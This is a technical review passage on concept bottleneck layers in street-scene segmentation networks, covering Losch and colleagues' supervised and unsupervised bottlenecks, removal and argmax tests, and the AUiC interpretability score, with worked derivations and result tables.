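A direct comparison supports the same conclusion. Losch and colleagues built bottlenecks of five sizes, from six to 86 concepts, once with relevant concepts and once with irrelevant ones. According to their later account, they picked the relevant concepts by hand and drew the others at random from the rest of Broden+. The relevant concepts gave clearly higher pixel accuracy in bottlenecks with fewer than about 60 concepts, but the difference was negligible at 86. They conjecture that a set of this size is "over complete", meaning that it has more concepts than the task needs.

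That doesn't explain why irrelevant concepts work at all. A more likely reason is that a detector for, say, an oven door outputs a number at every location of a street scene, even if the scene contains no ovens. The number is a weighted sum of 4,096 channels, so it varies with what the location shows, and might be higher on a metal shutter than on a tree. Layers retrained on streets can use 86 such numbers as measurements of the scene, regardless of which concepts the detectors are named after.

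How many measurements would be enough? Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, work this out for random weights, which stand for no concept whatsoever. Suppose that the activations at a location, although there are 4,096 of them, vary in only $m$ independent directions. Then $a = Uz$, where $z$ is a list of $m$ numbers and $U$ is a fixed matrix. A bottleneck of random weighted sums, with weights $P$, outputs $s = Pa = PUz$. If it has at least $m$ channels, the original activations can almost always be recovered exactly as

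$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}s$$

where $(PU)^{\dagger}$ is the matrix that undoes $PU$. The later layers could then rebuild the old layer from meaningless channels and carry on as before.

This argument depends mostly on the assumption that $m$ is small. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proves, without that assumption, that the expected error of a random bottleneck falls linearly with the number of channels and reaches zero only when there are as many channels as original features. For 86 channels and 4,096 features, this guarantees a reduction of only about 2%. So if irrelevant concepts do as well as relevant ones, the layer's useful activity must lie in far fewer than 4,096 directions, which is plausible for a layer used to separate 19 classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested random bottlenecks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that they classified about as well as bottlenecks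 of the same size trained on named concepts.

The 2019 result is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. Losch and colleagues didn't include random weights in their comparison, and detectors for irrelevant concepts may still pick up edges and textures that matter in street scenes. They also compared the two sets of concepts only by pixel accuracy. Going from 162 concepts to 70 lowered pixel accuracy by a little over one point but mIoU by more than three, so a negligible difference in accuracy could accompany a real one in mIoU. Still, I expect any such gap to be modest, and a good segmentation score is clearly poor evidence that the later layers use a channel for the concept it is named after.

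### Removing the evidence for a class

The removal test addresses that question more directly. Losch and colleagues set the positive values of all concepts related to one class to zero everywhere, then ran the later layers again without retraining. If the network relies on building parts to recognise buildings, removing the building concepts should make it fail on buildings and little else. The scores below are IoU in percent over the whole validation set.

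| Concepts removed | Building | Wall | Car | Truck | Motorbike | Bike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 51.4 | 93.9 | 81.1 | 63.2 | 74.1 |
| Block 4: building | 0.0 | 2.8 | 93.2 | 67.5 | 58.2 | 70.4 |
| Block 4: car | 90.4 | 33.4 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| Block 4: motorbike | 91.2 | 47.6 | 93.5 | 80.1 | 8.9 | 72.0 |
| Block 4: bike | 91.1 | 49.3 | 93.7 | 81.0 | 11.6 | 7.7 |
| Pyramid: building | 25.5 | 36.8 | 92.5 | 70.1 | 58.5 | 72.6 |
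| Pyramid: car | 90.3 | 48.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 | 56.4 | 73.5 |
| Pyramid: motorbike | 90.8 | 50.3 | 93.2 | 70.9 | 22.4 | 73.0 |
| Pyramid: bike | 90.9 | 49.2 | 93.1 | 71.2 | 32.8 | 39.1 |

Removing the building concepts from the bottleneck after block 4 lowers the score for buildings from 91.4 to 0.0 and barely changes the score for cars. The later layers evidently depend on these channels to identify buildings. Network Dissection cannot establish this kind of dependence for any channel it labels.

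The drop in the score for "wall" from 51.4 to 2.8 is harder to interpret. One of the five building parts is itself called "wall", so the test may have removed the evidence for free-standing walls too. But in the one image that Losch and colleagues show, the network with the block 4 bottleneck relabels the building as wall, which could explain the low score on its own. If walls covered 10,000 pixels and buildings 300,000, a network that found every wall pixel but also labeled every building pixel "wall" would have an IoU for walls of 10,000/310,000, or about 3%. With the bottleneck after the pyramid module, the network labels the same building as sky instead, and the score for "wall" is still 36.8.

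Relabelling could also explain an asymmetry between bikes and motorbikes. Removing the bike concepts at block 4 lowers the motorbike score to 11.6, while removing the motorbike concepts leaves the bike score at 72.0. Losch and colleagues note that the two classes share concepts such as wheels and handlebars, but sharing should affect both classes. If bikes cover many more pixels than motorbikes, as seems likely in German cities, then bikes mislabelled as motorbikes would greatly lower the motorbike score, while the reverse mistake would barely change the bike score. A count of which labels replaced which would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't give one.

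After the pyramid module, buildings still have an IoU of 25.5 and bikes 39.1 when all their own concepts are switched off. Some information about buildings must therefore reach the classifier through channels named after other things. The pyramid module may contribute to this, since it mixes averages of the surroundings into every location.

### Reading errors off the channels

Losch and colleagues also used the 70 channels to look for the causes of wrong labels, with the bottleneck after the pyramid module. The classifier at that point uses only 3 by 3 locations for each decision. They averaged each channel over those nine locations to get 70 numbers per decision, and rescaled each channel to have mean zero and standard deviation one. They then grouped decisions with similar numbers into clusters and compared each cluster of errors with the nearest cluster of correct decisions. They identified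 three patterns from this comparison.

In the first, the concept detectors respond incorrectly to the image. The network labels construction beacons, which belong to the class "sign", as persons with over 90% confidence. At the beacons, the skin channel is more than four standard deviations above its mean, probably because of their colour, and the feet channel is also high.

The second pattern is conflicting evidence. A person standing between parked cars activates the right body-part channels, but the surroundings activate the car channels more strongly, so the network outputs "car".

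In the third, the evidence is missing, mostly in dark or blurry regions. One person in a doorway is clearly visible, but the channels for leg, torso and foot stay low and the network outputs "building". Losch and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may have lost the information. Alternatively, those layers may have kept it, and the linear detectors, trained on other kinds of photographs, failed to pick it up.

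The beacon example shows how a bottleneck can help an engineer, who could respond by adding orange plastic to the training images for "skin". It is less clear how common such patterns are. For the class "person", the method found 1,105 error clusters, which averaged 32 decisions but only 1.3 images each. Most clusters are therefore one mistake about one object, counted at many neighbouring locations. Losch and colleagues also read the channels themselves and didn't test whether other people could use them to diagnose errors, a test Bucher and colleagues had run with text.

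Their last experiment used the channels to estimate how far to trust each label. For every class, they trained a small network to predict from the 70 channels whether the class was present, then ranked all pixels by its confidence in the predicted label. They could label 76.3% of the pixels with 99% accuracy. The main network labels 94.7% of all pixels correctly, so if the 99% is an average, roughly one in five of the remaining pixels is wrong. Ranking pixels by the gap between the main network's two highest class probabilities worked slightly better. The concept channels therefore retain most of the information about confidence but add nothing to what the output already provides.

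### No measure of alignment yet

The 2019 paper argues that fixing the concepts in advance ensures that each channel has a clear meaning. Each channel takes its name, such as "wheel", from the labels used to train it. The paper doesn't report how accurate the 70 detectors were on Broden+, or how well their maps overlapped with wheels and windows in Cityscapes.

Training a detector on concept labels does little to guarantee that it will recognise the concept in a different kind of image. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed this with artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes, where the true concepts are known. They trained concept detectors on pictures that showed the same concepts in a very different style. The detectors were 98% accurate on pictures in that style and 77% accurate on the target pictures. A classifier trained on the detectors' outputs still classified every target picture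 correctly, because it had learned to work with the faulty channels. When they replaced it with a classifier that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes, accuracy fell to 21%. Losch and colleagues similarly trained their detectors on the mixed photographs of Broden+ and applied them to German street scenes, and the retrained later layers could have hidden a similar failure.

Checking would have required concept labels on some of the target images. Marcos and colleagues did this for their landscapes by having four annotators mark the 33 attributes on 90 photographs that the network never trained on. For street scenes, Losch and colleagues first reported such a check in 2021, together with the AUiC and two revised layers, the supervised SSB and the unsupervised USB.

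## 2020 to 2021: supervised and unsupervised bottleneck layers

In 2020 Losch and colleagues presented two revised bottlenecks at a conference, and in their 2021 paper they tested both in PSPNet and MS-OCRNet. The supervised semantic bottleneck (SSB) keeps the 2019 approach of training each channel on a named concept. The unsupervised one (USB) uses no concept labels and pushes the network to activate a single channel at each location.

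Losch and colleagues set three goals for both layers: as few channels as possible, one concept per channel, and little loss of segmentation mIoU. In *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, a short workshop version of the work, Losch, Fritz and Schiele compare one concept per channel to ordinary classification, where training already ties each output channel to one class. They concede in the 2021 paper that a layer with many channels can still have readable ones, but fewer channels leave less to read. A 70-channel bottleneck after PSPNet's pyramid module reduces the output for a full-size street photograph from 134 million numbers to 2.3 million. It also passes less information to the later layers, which makes the mIoU harder to preserve.

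### A 1×1 convolution between two stages

Both layers are 1×1 convolutions, so they process each location separately. At each location, the layer computes $s = Wx + b$, where $x$ is the list of incoming values. This is the same kind of linear function as the 2019 detectors.

With 70 channels after stage 4, such a layer has 71,750 parameters, so it can pick out only concepts that a weighted sum of the existing 1,024 channels already separates. *Show and Tell* (2025) still uses this design in a concept bottleneck model, which turns a network's maps into concept maps with a single 1×1 convolution. It applies the same step to vision transformers after arranging their outputs in a grid.

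Losch and colleagues put the bottleneck layer between two stages of the ResNet, where no shortcut crosses it. Each stage consists of blocks that add their result to their own input, $B(x) = F(x) + x$, so if the bottleneck were inside $F$, the added $x$ would carry the old channels around it. As in 2019, they resize the next layer to accept fewer channels. They do not add a layer to expand the bottleneck back to the old size, because this might have given the network unintended extra capacity.

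They tried three positions in each network. The early one is after stage 3, the middle one is after stage 4, and the late one is after the pyramid module in PSPNet and after stage 5 in MS-OCRNet.

### The supervised layer

The SSB uses the same 70 street concepts as the 2019 network, again with separate scores for the 59 parts and the 11 materials. During training, a softmax turns each set of scores into probabilities that add up to one:

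$$\sigma(s)_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss is $-\log \sigma(s)_c$, where $c$ is the concept that annotators marked at that location. On a car wheel, the loss is 0.22 if the layer gives "car wheel" a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1.

As in 2019, the split lets one location be both "car door" and "metal". In a single softmax, the probability of "metal" could approach one only if the probability of "car door" approached zero. The split also prevents missing labels from being treated as negatives. In Broden+, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, the material labels come from one collection of 19,142 images and the part labels from two others, so a photograph with material labels has no part labels. A joint classifier would learn from such a photograph that a metal car door is metal and not a car door.

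Training has the same two phases as it did for the 2019 network. The SSB trains for five passes over Broden+, and then the later layers train for 60 passes over the Cityscapes training images. At 16 images per step, the second phase takes about 11,000 steps, close to the 10,000 in the 2019 experiments.

The later layers receive the raw scores $s$, without the softmax. Losch and colleagues compared the two options once, with the SSB after PSPNet's pyramid module. The network reached a segmentation mIoU of 74.7% without the softmax and 43.0% with it. They don't explain the difference, but a softmax discards much of the information in the scores. Scores of 8, 2 and 1 become 0.997, 0.002 and 0.001, while scores of 12, 2 and 1 become 1.000, 0.000 and 0.000, so the later layers receive nearly the same input in both cases. The softmax also hides how well the concepts fit overall. A tree matches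 none of the 59 parts, and its raw scores can all be low, but its probabilities must still add up to one.

The scores without the softmax are as follows.

| SSB placed after | Channels it replaces | PSPNet mIoU | MS-OCRNet mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | – | 77.6% | 79.6% |
| Stage 3 | 512 | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Stage 4 | 1,024 | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| Stage 5 | 2,048 | – | 77.3% |
| Pyramid module | 4,096 | 74.7% | – |

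PSPNet loses almost nothing with a bottleneck after stage 4 and 2.9 points with one after the pyramid module. MS-OCRNet loses between 1.4 and 2.3 points, and slightly more the later the bottleneck comes. Differences of a few tenths probably mean little, since the paper gives one score per configuration and no estimate of the variation between training runs. It also lacks the control from 2019, a network without a bottleneck that gets the same extra training. That training alone lowered PSPNet's mIoU in 2019, so it may explain some of the losses here.

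Other attempts to build readable layers into segmentation networks have sometimes reduced performance more. Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues (2026), in *PiPS*, cite two networks that explain each label by comparing image regions with learned examples. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, these score 72.0% and 71.8%, compared with 77.7% for the ordinary network they modify. However, the reduction depends on the dataset. The second network, introduced in *Multi-Scale Grouped Prototypes for Interpretable Semantic Segmentation* (2024), outperformed its ordinary counterpart on ADE20K, a collection of varied scenes.

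Adamczyk and colleagues avoid any loss of performance. They rotate the channels just before the final classifier and rotate the classifier's weights to match, so the predictions stay exactly the same, as in the rotation test of Network Dissection. They choose the rotation so that each new channel responds to a compact region. The number of channels doesn't change, so the method makes no progress toward the first of the three goals.

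### The unsupervised layer: from softmax to a single choice

An SSB can only have channels for concepts that someone has labelled. When Losch and colleagues looked for more street concepts to add to their 70, they found candidates such as mirror, column, stairway and door. Most of these were already in the list as parts of objects, or had labels only in very different scenes, such as indoor scenes for mirrors. The USB avoids this problem because the network learns its own categories.

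The USB is again a 1×1 convolution, but here the softmax stays in the network, so the output at each location is $p = \sigma(Wx + b)$. Losch and colleagues train the USB and all the later layers together on Cityscapes. They want a one-hot output, in which one channel is 1 and all the others are 0. Argmax, which selects the channel with the largest score, would produce this, but gradient descent can't train through it because a small change to a weight usually leaves the same channel selected, so the gradient is zero. They tried two ways of approximating argmax with a softmax.

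One is to add a penalty on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread:

$$R = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of locations, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty relative to the segmentation loss. They set $\lambda$ to 0.1. With three channels, the entropy is 1.10 when each probability is 1/3, 0.39 when the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and zero when the output is one-hot.

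The other is temperature annealing, which divides the scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax and lowers $T$ during training:

$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{Wx+b}{T}\right), \qquad T_t = T_\tau + (T_0 - T_\tau)\left(1 - \frac{t}{\tau}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The temperature falls from $T_0 = 1$ to $T_\tau = 0.01$ over $\tau$ steps. With $\gamma = 10$ it falls quickly, reaching 0.011 halfway through the schedule. The published formula has $T_0$ as its first term, which is evidently a misprint, since the temperature would then start at 1.99 and never fall below 1.

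Suppose a USB has three channels, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 at one location. At another location, the first two channels have nearly equal scores of 2 and 1.9. If the temperature fell and the scores stayed the same, the outputs would change as follows.

| Point in the schedule | Temperature | Output for scores 2, 1, 0 | Output for scores 2, 1.9, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.490, 0.444, 0.066 |
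| 10% | 0.36 | 0.940, 0.056, 0.003 | 0.569, 0.429, 0.002 |
| 25% | 0.07 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.821, 0.179, 0.000 |
| End | 0.01 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 |

The near tie takes longer to resolve because how close the softmax output is to one-hot depends on the gap between the two highest scores relative to the temperature. For $n$ channels whose two highest scores differ by $g$, *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives an upper bound of $2(n-1)e^{-g/T}$ on the distance between the softmax output and the one-hot output. With three channels and a gap of 1, the bound is 1.47 at a temperature of 1, which is too large to guarantee anything, and 0.0002 at a temperature of 0.1.

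Training can't start at a temperature of 0.01, because a nearly one-hot softmax has the same problem as argmax. The largest output, $p$, changes with its own score at a rate of $p(1-p)/T$, where $T$ is the temperature. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, this rate is 0.22 at a temperature of 1 and practically zero at 0.01. Starting at a higher temperature lets the network learn which channel should respond to what, and lowering it later makes the outputs nearly one-hot.

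### The argmax test

After training, Losch and colleagues replaced the softmax with argmax and measured the segmentation mIoU again without retraining. This tests whether the network still relies on a distributed representation. Argmax sets every channel except the winning one to zero, so the mIoU should fall if the later layers also use the small values in the other channels, and change little if they don't. In the table, 4×50 means four parallel bottlenecks with 50 channels each, and all the results are for PSPNet.

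| USB placed after | Bottlenecks × channels | Entropy penalty: softmax | Entropy penalty: argmax | Annealing: softmax | Annealing: argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 3 | 2×50 | 73.0% | 0.1% | 73.6% | 71.7% |
| Stage 3 | 4×50 | 74.0% | 36.7% | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Stage 4 | 2×10 | 75.7% | 32.9% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| Stage 4 | 2×50 | 76.0% | 25.8% | 75.8% | 75.5% |

With the softmax in place, the two methods perform about equally well, so the task score alone does not distinguish them. When argmax replaces the softmax, every network trained with the entropy penalty loses at least half of its mIoU, and one falls far below the 10% that a fixed label map gets on the Cityscapes test images. The annealed networks lose at most 1.9 points.

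The likely reason is that at $\lambda = 0.1$, the network can still reduce its total loss by keeping the smaller values when they help it segment the image, despite the entropy penalty. Annealing largely prevents this, because by the middle of the schedule the softmax assigns values near zero to all but the highest-scoring channels. In principle the network could compensate by shrinking the gaps between its scores a hundredfold, but the small drops with argmax show that it mostly doesn't.

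A large drop in accuracy is harder to interpret than a small one, because it shows that these later layers depend on the smaller values, but not that the winning channels hold too little information for the task. Layers that have only received outputs such as 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 may fail on 1, 0 and 0 but still do well after some retraining. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) study the same problem in networks of logic gates, where each unit uses a weighted mixture of 16 gates during training and afterwards keeps only the one with the highest weight. They call the resulting loss of accuracy the discretization gap, and note that methods for designing network architectures often reduce it by retraining after the choice. They reduce the gap by 98% in their own networks by adding noise to the weights and using only the highest-weighted gate during training too, while still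 computing gradients from the mixture.

Losch and colleagues' results favour annealing over one particular setting of the entropy penalty, but they don't show that entropy penalties can't work. *PEML* (2026), on training one model for several tasks, uses an entropy penalty to select among design options and loses only 0.7 percentage points when it switches from softmax to argmax. It also derives a bound that helps explain why its results differ from theirs. If the winning option has a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, the switch changes the objective by at most $2L\epsilon$, where $L$ measures how sharply the objective responds to changes in the weights. A large drop can therefore come from outputs that are still far from one-hot, or from later layers that are very sensitive to small values. Losch and colleagues don't report the entropy their networks reached or results for a larger $\lambda$,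 so it isn't clear which explanation applies to their networks.

### Few active channels

Many USB channels never have the highest value at any location in the 500 validation images. Losch and colleagues call a channel active if its output is above zero at least once during validation, and they report the number of active channels and the mIoU after argmax. All of these USBs use annealing. "Late" again means the pyramid module in PSPNet and stage 5 in MS-OCRNet.

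| Position | Bottlenecks × channels | PSPNet: active | PSPNet: mIoU | MS-OCRNet: active | MS-OCRNet: mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | – | all | 77.6% | all | 79.6% |
| Stage 3 | 2×50 | 33 | 71.7% | 17 | 76.0% |
| Stage 3 | 4×50 | 60 | 73.3% | 48 | 77.4% |
| Stage 4 | 1×50 | 18 | 72.4% | 12 | 75.9% |
| Stage 4 | 2×10 | 16 | 75.0% | 11 | 77.5% |
| Stage 4 | 2×50 | 14 | 75.5% | 20 | 77.3% |
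| Late | 1×50 | 40 | 77.5% | 23 | 77.2% |
| Late | 2×10 | 19 | 75.4% | 17 | 77.4% |
| Late | 2×50 | 31 | 75.6% | 23 | 78.0% |

In Losch and colleagues' results, the networks with about 20 active channels or fewer score at least two points below the ordinary ones. Only PSPNet with 40 active channels after the pyramid module matches its baseline. Their conclusion that about 20 channels are enough to fully retain performance from stage 4 onwards is therefore slightly overstated.

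With a single bottleneck after stage 4, MS-OCRNet still reaches 75.9%, even though each location passes on only one of 12 possible values instead of the original layer's 1,024 numbers. Twelve values are too few to give each of the 19 classes its own, so the later layers must tell some classes apart by the arrangement of values at nearby locations.

The unused channels are probably a side effect of annealing. A channel that doesn't have the highest value at any location by the time the temperature is low receives almost no gradient, so it is unlikely to recover. Losch and colleagues point out that methods that use a softmax to design architectures also leave many options unused.

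These results also help explain why the SSB fails with a softmax. At the same position in PSPNet, a USB with 19 active channels reaches 75.4%, even though argmax discards more information than a softmax, so a softmax is not a serious obstacle in itself. The USB learns its categories from the street scenes, whereas the SSB's categories come from Broden+ and stay frozen. The probabilities of the 70 named concepts seem to be a poor basis for labelling streets, and the SSB reaches 74.7% with raw scores because they carry much more information than those probabilities.

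### What parallel bottlenecks add

A one-hot bottleneck with $K$ channels can pass on $K$ different values per location. $N$ such bottlenecks side by side can pass on $K^N$ combinations with only $N \times K$ channels. One bottleneck with 50 channels distinguishes 50 cases, two with 10 channels each distinguish 100, and three with 10 channels each distinguish 1,000.

Losch and colleagues tried one to four bottlenecks, with 2 to 50 channels each, at all three positions in PSPNet. To save time, they trained on four images per step instead of 16, which lowered the ordinary network's score to 76.2%. The number of bottlenecks mattered most after stage 3, where one bottleneck with 50 channels reached 61.8% and three with 20 channels each reached 68.7%. At the two later positions, scores approached the ordinary network's at around 50 channels in total and then levelled off. Three bottlenecks with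 10 channels each preserved performance with the fewest channels, but one with 50 channels could also reach 75%.

They conclude that parallel bottlenecks are helpful but not necessary. A single bottleneck is also easier to interpret, because a person can colour each location by its active channel and see everything the later layers receive in one picture. With three, the later layers receive a combination of three channels at every location, which a person has to consider together. This brings back a little of the distributed representation that the layer was supposed to remove.

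However, there is a good reason to want more than one bottleneck. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) point out in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* that only mutually exclusive concepts produce one-hot codes. A location can't be both car and sky, but it can be both car and red. The SSB accounts for this by separating parts from materials. In a USB, nothing makes one bottleneck specialise in objects and another in colours, so each may end up with an arbitrary mixture.

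### Specialised channels without guaranteed meaning

One-hot outputs make channels specialise, because wherever one channel is on, the others in its bottleneck are off. But they don't ensure that a channel corresponds to anything a person could name. A channel that is on for wheels, traffic lights and manhole covers would pass the argmax test just as well as one for wheels alone. Losch and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not explicitly enforce semantic alignment". In their 2019 paper, they had criticised other unsupervised concept layers because nothing guarantees that people can interpret what those layers learn.

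Any meaning USB channels have must come from the segmentation task. A network that can pass on only a dozen or so values per location does best to give the same values to locations that need the same label. Channels should therefore be more likely to represent roads or buildings than wheels, unless wheels help to decide between labels.

A different training task can give much less interpretable results. Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, examined an agent that plays a survival game and represents each image of the game with codes from a learned set of 512. For each code, they used a heatmap method to find and crop the image regions that most influenced its selection, then used a separate image classifier to measure how similar those regions were to one another. For most codes, the regions were barely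 more similar than randomly chosen ones, but a handful of codes consistently corresponded to things like grass, water or stone.

Eaton and colleagues suggest that this happens because the agent's network only has to reconstruct the whole image from all its codes together, so its training doesn't require a separate code for each object. Training a USB encourages separate codes more strongly, because its later layers have to label every pixel. Still, the agent's codes show that forcing a network to make discrete choices isn't enough to make those choices meaningful.

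Doumanoglou and colleagues look for one-hot codes without retraining the network. They search for a rotation of a trained layer's channels that leaves only a few of the new channels above their thresholds at each location. Like the channels of a USB, the new channels have no names, so to find out what one stands for, a person has to look at the image patches that activate it most or compare its maps with labelled concepts.

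## 2020 to 2021: the AUiC score

USB channels have no names, and an SSB channel's name may not fit what the channel responds to in a street scene. To compare both with ordinary layers, Losch and colleagues needed a score that works on any layer, and they set three requirements for it. The score must be a single number, where 0 means that no channel can be aligned with a concept and 1 means perfect overlap. It must not depend on how a layer's activations are distributed, so that the 0/1 outputs of a USB can be compared with the unbounded outputs of an SSB. It must also not favour concepts because of the area they cover.

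Their answer was the Area Under inspectability Curve (AUiC), which they introduced in the 2020 conference version of the work. Losch's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Trustworthiness of Deep Learning via Inspectable and Robust Representations* (2024), restates it unchanged.

### From activation maps to one number

As in Network Dissection, the calculation treats each channel as a crude concept detector. For a threshold $\theta$, the mask of channel $k$ contains every pixel where the activation exceeds $\theta$. The alignment mIoU of channel $k$ and concept $c$, $\text{mIoU}_{k,c}(\theta)$, measures the overlap between this mask and the labelled pixels of $c$, pooled over all images.

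Pooling the pixels across images handles images without the concept sensibly. If a wheel channel fires on a street image with no wheels, the false pixels enlarge the union and lower the score in proportion to their number. If IoU were computed separately for each image, a single false pixel would give that image an IoU of zero for the concept.

Network Dissection fixes the threshold in advance. AUiC instead tries many thresholds and keeps the best one for each pair of channel and concept. It then assigns the channel the concept with the highest result:

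$$\theta^*_{k,c} = \arg\max_\theta \text{mIoU}_{k,c}(\theta), \qquad c^*_k = \arg\max_c \text{mIoU}_{k,c}(\theta^*_{k,c})$$

The symbol $m_k$ denotes the alignment mIoU that channel $k$ reaches with its best concept and threshold. In a made-up dataset of 10,000 pixels, wheels cover 200 pixels and vehicles, including their wheels, cover 2,000. One channel gives the following results at three thresholds.

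| Threshold | Pixels in mask | On wheels | mIoU, wheel | On vehicles | mIoU, vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 190 | 0.55 | 700 | 0.57 |
| Middle | 250 | 150 | 0.74 | 240 | 0.47 |
| High | 60 | 58 | 0.64 | 60 | 0.42 |

"Wheel" scores highest at the middle threshold, with 0.74, and "vehicle" at the low threshold, with 0.57. The channel therefore counts as a wheel channel with $m_k = 0.74$. At the low threshold alone, it would have counted as a vehicle channel.

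The last step turns the values $m_k$ of all $K$ channels into one number. For any pass mark $\xi$, one can count the fraction of channels with $m_k \geq \xi$. Losch and colleagues did not want the score to depend on a single pass mark, so they take the area under the curve of this fraction as $\xi$ rises from 0.5 to 1:

$$\text{AUiC} = \frac{2}{K}\int_{0.5}^{1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{I}(m_k \geq \xi)\, d\xi$$

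The factor 2 is there because the interval is only half a unit long.

### A simpler form of the score

The papers leave AUiC as an integral. The simplification below is not in them, but it follows directly from the definition. A channel with $m_k = 0.74$ passes every mark from 0.5 to 0.74 and fails every higher one, so it adds 0.24 to the integral. A channel with $m_k$ below 0.5 never passes and adds nothing. Each channel therefore adds $\max(0, m_k - 0.5)$, and doubling and averaging gives

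$$\text{AUiC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\; 2m_k - 1)$$

So despite its name, AUiC is an average over channels. Losch and colleagues list four channels from an SSB after PSPNet's pyramid module, whose best matches score 0.58, 0.57, 0.53 and 0.53. These contribute 0.16, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.06, so a layer of only these four would have an AUiC of 0.42/4, or 0.105. The integral gives the same result. All four channels pass at thresholds up to 0.53, two pass from there to 0.57, and one passes from there to 0.58. The area is $0.03 + 0.5 \times 0.04 + 0.25 \times 0.01 = 0.0525$, which doubles to 0.105.

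If every channel passes 0.5, the AUiC equals twice the mean of $m_k$ minus one. A score of 0.05, which is about what some ordinary layers have, corresponds to a mean alignment mIoU of 0.525, and a score of 0.6, about the highest for the bottlenecks, corresponds to 0.8. The twelvefold difference in AUiC is therefore a much smaller difference in mean mIoU. This conversion doesn't hold if some channels fall below 0.5. For example, a layer where 5% of the channels match a concept perfectly and the rest match nothing also scores 0.05.

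A little more algebra relates a channel's contribution to the plain IoU. Let $i$ be the share of all pixels that lie in both the mask and the concept, and $s$ the share that lie in at least one of them. Then $m = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{i}{s} + \frac{1-s}{1-i}\right)$, and so

$$2m - 1 = \frac{i}{s} - \frac{s-i}{1-i}$$

The first term is the plain IoU, and the second is the number of wrongly classified pixels divided by the number of pixels outside the overlap. For small concepts and small masks, the second term is close to zero, so the contribution is nearly equal to the plain IoU. A typical channel in a layer with an AUiC of 0.05 therefore overlaps a small concept with an IoU of about 0.05, barely above the 0.04 threshold for a detector in Network Dissection.

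### Channels that contribute nothing

An alignment mIoU of 0.5 can mean almost no alignment, since a channel that is always off gets 0.49 for a concept that covers 2% of the pixels. Every channel can do at least this well, because a high enough threshold empties any mask. This is probably why the integral starts at 0.5, although Losch and colleagues don't give a reason. The always-off channel would contribute $2 \times 0.49 - 1 = -0.02$, which the formula replaces with zero.

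A channel that fires independently of the concept also gets nothing. Suppose the concept covers a share $p$ of the pixels and the mask a share $q$. By chance, they overlap on $pq$ of the pixels, which gives

$$m = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{pq}{p+q-pq} + \frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{1-pq}\right)$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $q = 0.10$, the two terms are 0.017 and 0.884, and $m$ is 0.45. If both shares are one half, both terms are 0.33 and so is $m$. No other choice helps. For a given average $r$ of $p$ and $q$, both terms are largest when $p = q = r$, and their sum is then

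$$\frac{2-2r+2r^2}{2+r-r^2}$$

The denominator exceeds the numerator by $3r(1-r)$, so the sum stays below 1 and $m$ stays below 0.5. AUiC therefore has a meaningful zero, at least when there is enough data for chance overlaps to average out.

A channel can also score zero while carrying perfect information about a concept. If it is inactive on wheels and active everywhere else, a later layer can detect wheels just as easily by giving it a negative weight. But the mask includes only high activations, so this channel doesn't match "wheel" at any threshold.

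### Stability across thresholds

AUiC uses the best threshold for each channel, and the 2021 paper adds a second number to show how much depends on that choice. For each channel, Losch and colleagues keep the assigned concept and integrate the alignment mIoU over all thresholds:

$$\Delta_k = \int \text{mIoU}_{k,c^*_k}(\theta)\, d\theta$$

They then calculate the AUiC again with $\Delta_k$ in place of $m_k$ and divide the result by the original AUiC. With the simplification above, this stability $S$ becomes

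$$S = \frac{\sum_k \max(0,\; 2\Delta_k - 1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\; 2m_k - 1)}$$

$\Delta_k$ is comparable with $m_k$ only if the thresholds span a range of length one, for instance because the activations have been rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The paper doesn't specify the range, but if its length is one, $\Delta_k$ is the average alignment mIoU over all thresholds. For example, a channel that reaches 0.8 for a fifth of the thresholds and 0.5 for the rest has an average of 0.56, so its stability is 0.12/0.60, or 0.2. If the other thresholds gave 0.4 instead of 0.5, the average would drop to 0.48 and the stability to zero, although the best match would still be 0.8.

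The paper reports these stabilities, averaged over three sets of concept labels.

| Position | Ordinary layer | Simple bottleneck | SSB | USB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 3 | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.047 | 0.938 |
| Stage 4 | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.099 | 0.945 |
| Pyramid module | 0.099 | 0.082 | 0.099 | 0.947 |

The high values for the USB follow from its design. A channel that outputs only 0 or 1 has the same mask at every threshold in between, so its stability should be exactly 1 whatever it responds to. The values near 0.94 would make sense if about 6% of the tested thresholds fell at the end of the range, where the mask is empty. A USB channel that responds to both wheels and traffic lights would be just as stable as one that responds only to wheels, as long as it passes 0.5 for one of them.

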